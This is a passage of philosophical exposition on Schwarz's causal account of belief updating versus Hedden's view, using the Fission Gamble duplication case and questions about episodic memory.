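Schwarz agrees that rational belief shouldn't depend on theories of identity, but he thinks conditionalization doesn't need them. Whenever an updating process produces one belief-state from another, we can ask how that process should go. Lefty's and Righty's states both came from Ruth's, so both people count as continuations of her for this purpose, whether or not either is the same person as Ruth. By treating conditionalization as a rule for this process, Schwarz also answers Hedden's question about why the earlier credences matter.

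The connection has to be causal. In one version of his duplicate case, Schwarz imagines someone making many copies of another man's brain and altering them at random until one happens to match yours. That brain has your beliefs, but they didn't develop from yours, so it doesn't count as you. Schwarz admits it is hard to say exactly where to draw the line. A teletransporter that preserved only half of Ruth's opinions would raise Hedden's worry about degrees again.

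Schwarz tests the approach with a case he calls Fission Gamble. While Ruth and her friend Pedro sleep, an experimenter tosses a coin with a 99% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, he divides Pedro into 99 duplicates and puts them and Ruth in 100 identical rooms, one person to a room. If it lands tails, he divides Ruth into 99 duplicates instead, and Pedro gets the remaining room. Everyone knows the plan. Ruth wakes up and can tell that she isn't Pedro.

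Before she slept, her credence in heads was 0.99. Schwarz thinks it should stay there, since she has learned nothing that she didn't expect. But suppose she sets her earlier credence aside, considers only her present evidence, and treats herself as equally likely to be in any of the rooms. After heads, only one of the 100 people waking up isn't a Pedro. After tails, 99 of them aren't. The two possibilities come out equal:

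heads: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

tails: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

Her credence in heads therefore falls to 0.5. She has forgotten nothing, so her memory isn't to blame.

Tying the answer to personal identity gives a third result. If nobody survives being divided, Ruth could reason that she still exists, so the coin must have landed heads. Schwarz rejects this too. Some physicists think that people constantly divide as the universe branches, and the same reasoning would let anyone refute that view just by noticing that they still exist.

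The case tests the figure 0.99 less decisively. If the experiment is run 100 times, with 99 heads and one tails, and Ruth always wakes up confident of heads, she is right in 99 of the runs. But 99 Ruths wake up after heads and another 99 after the single tails, so half of them are wrong. Someone who thinks each Ruth should count equally has a reason to prefer 0.5. Both sides can calculate their answers without deciding which duplicate, if any, is really Ruth.

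### How much episodic memory updating needs

On Hedden's view, updating doesn't require Ruth to be connected to an earlier self. Her episodic memories matter only because what she seems to remember is part of her present evidence. If she lost them, she would have less evidence, but she could still reason correctly from the rest.

On Schwarz's view, her October credences have to develop from her September ones, including her conditional credences about how Daniel would behave if there had been a quarrel. Beliefs can persist without recall, so this doesn't require her to remember the wedding. Reid's general has forgotten being beaten, but the beating may have convinced him that orchard owners keep a close watch, and he may have been revising that opinion ever since. His present credence would then have developed from the boy's through a series of updates.

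She needs episodic memory only to answer a new question about the wedding or to reconsider her interpretation of the evening, and even then a written record or another witness might work instead.

If she does go back to the wedding and a distorted memory moves her from 0.3 to 0.5 before she takes account of the news, her new credence still comes partly from her old beliefs about Daniel and partly from what she saw in the spring. We can call the change a mistake in her updating because her earlier state led to the new one. If someone had instead erased her opinions and installed a credence of 0.5 that did not depend on them, she would not have updated at all.
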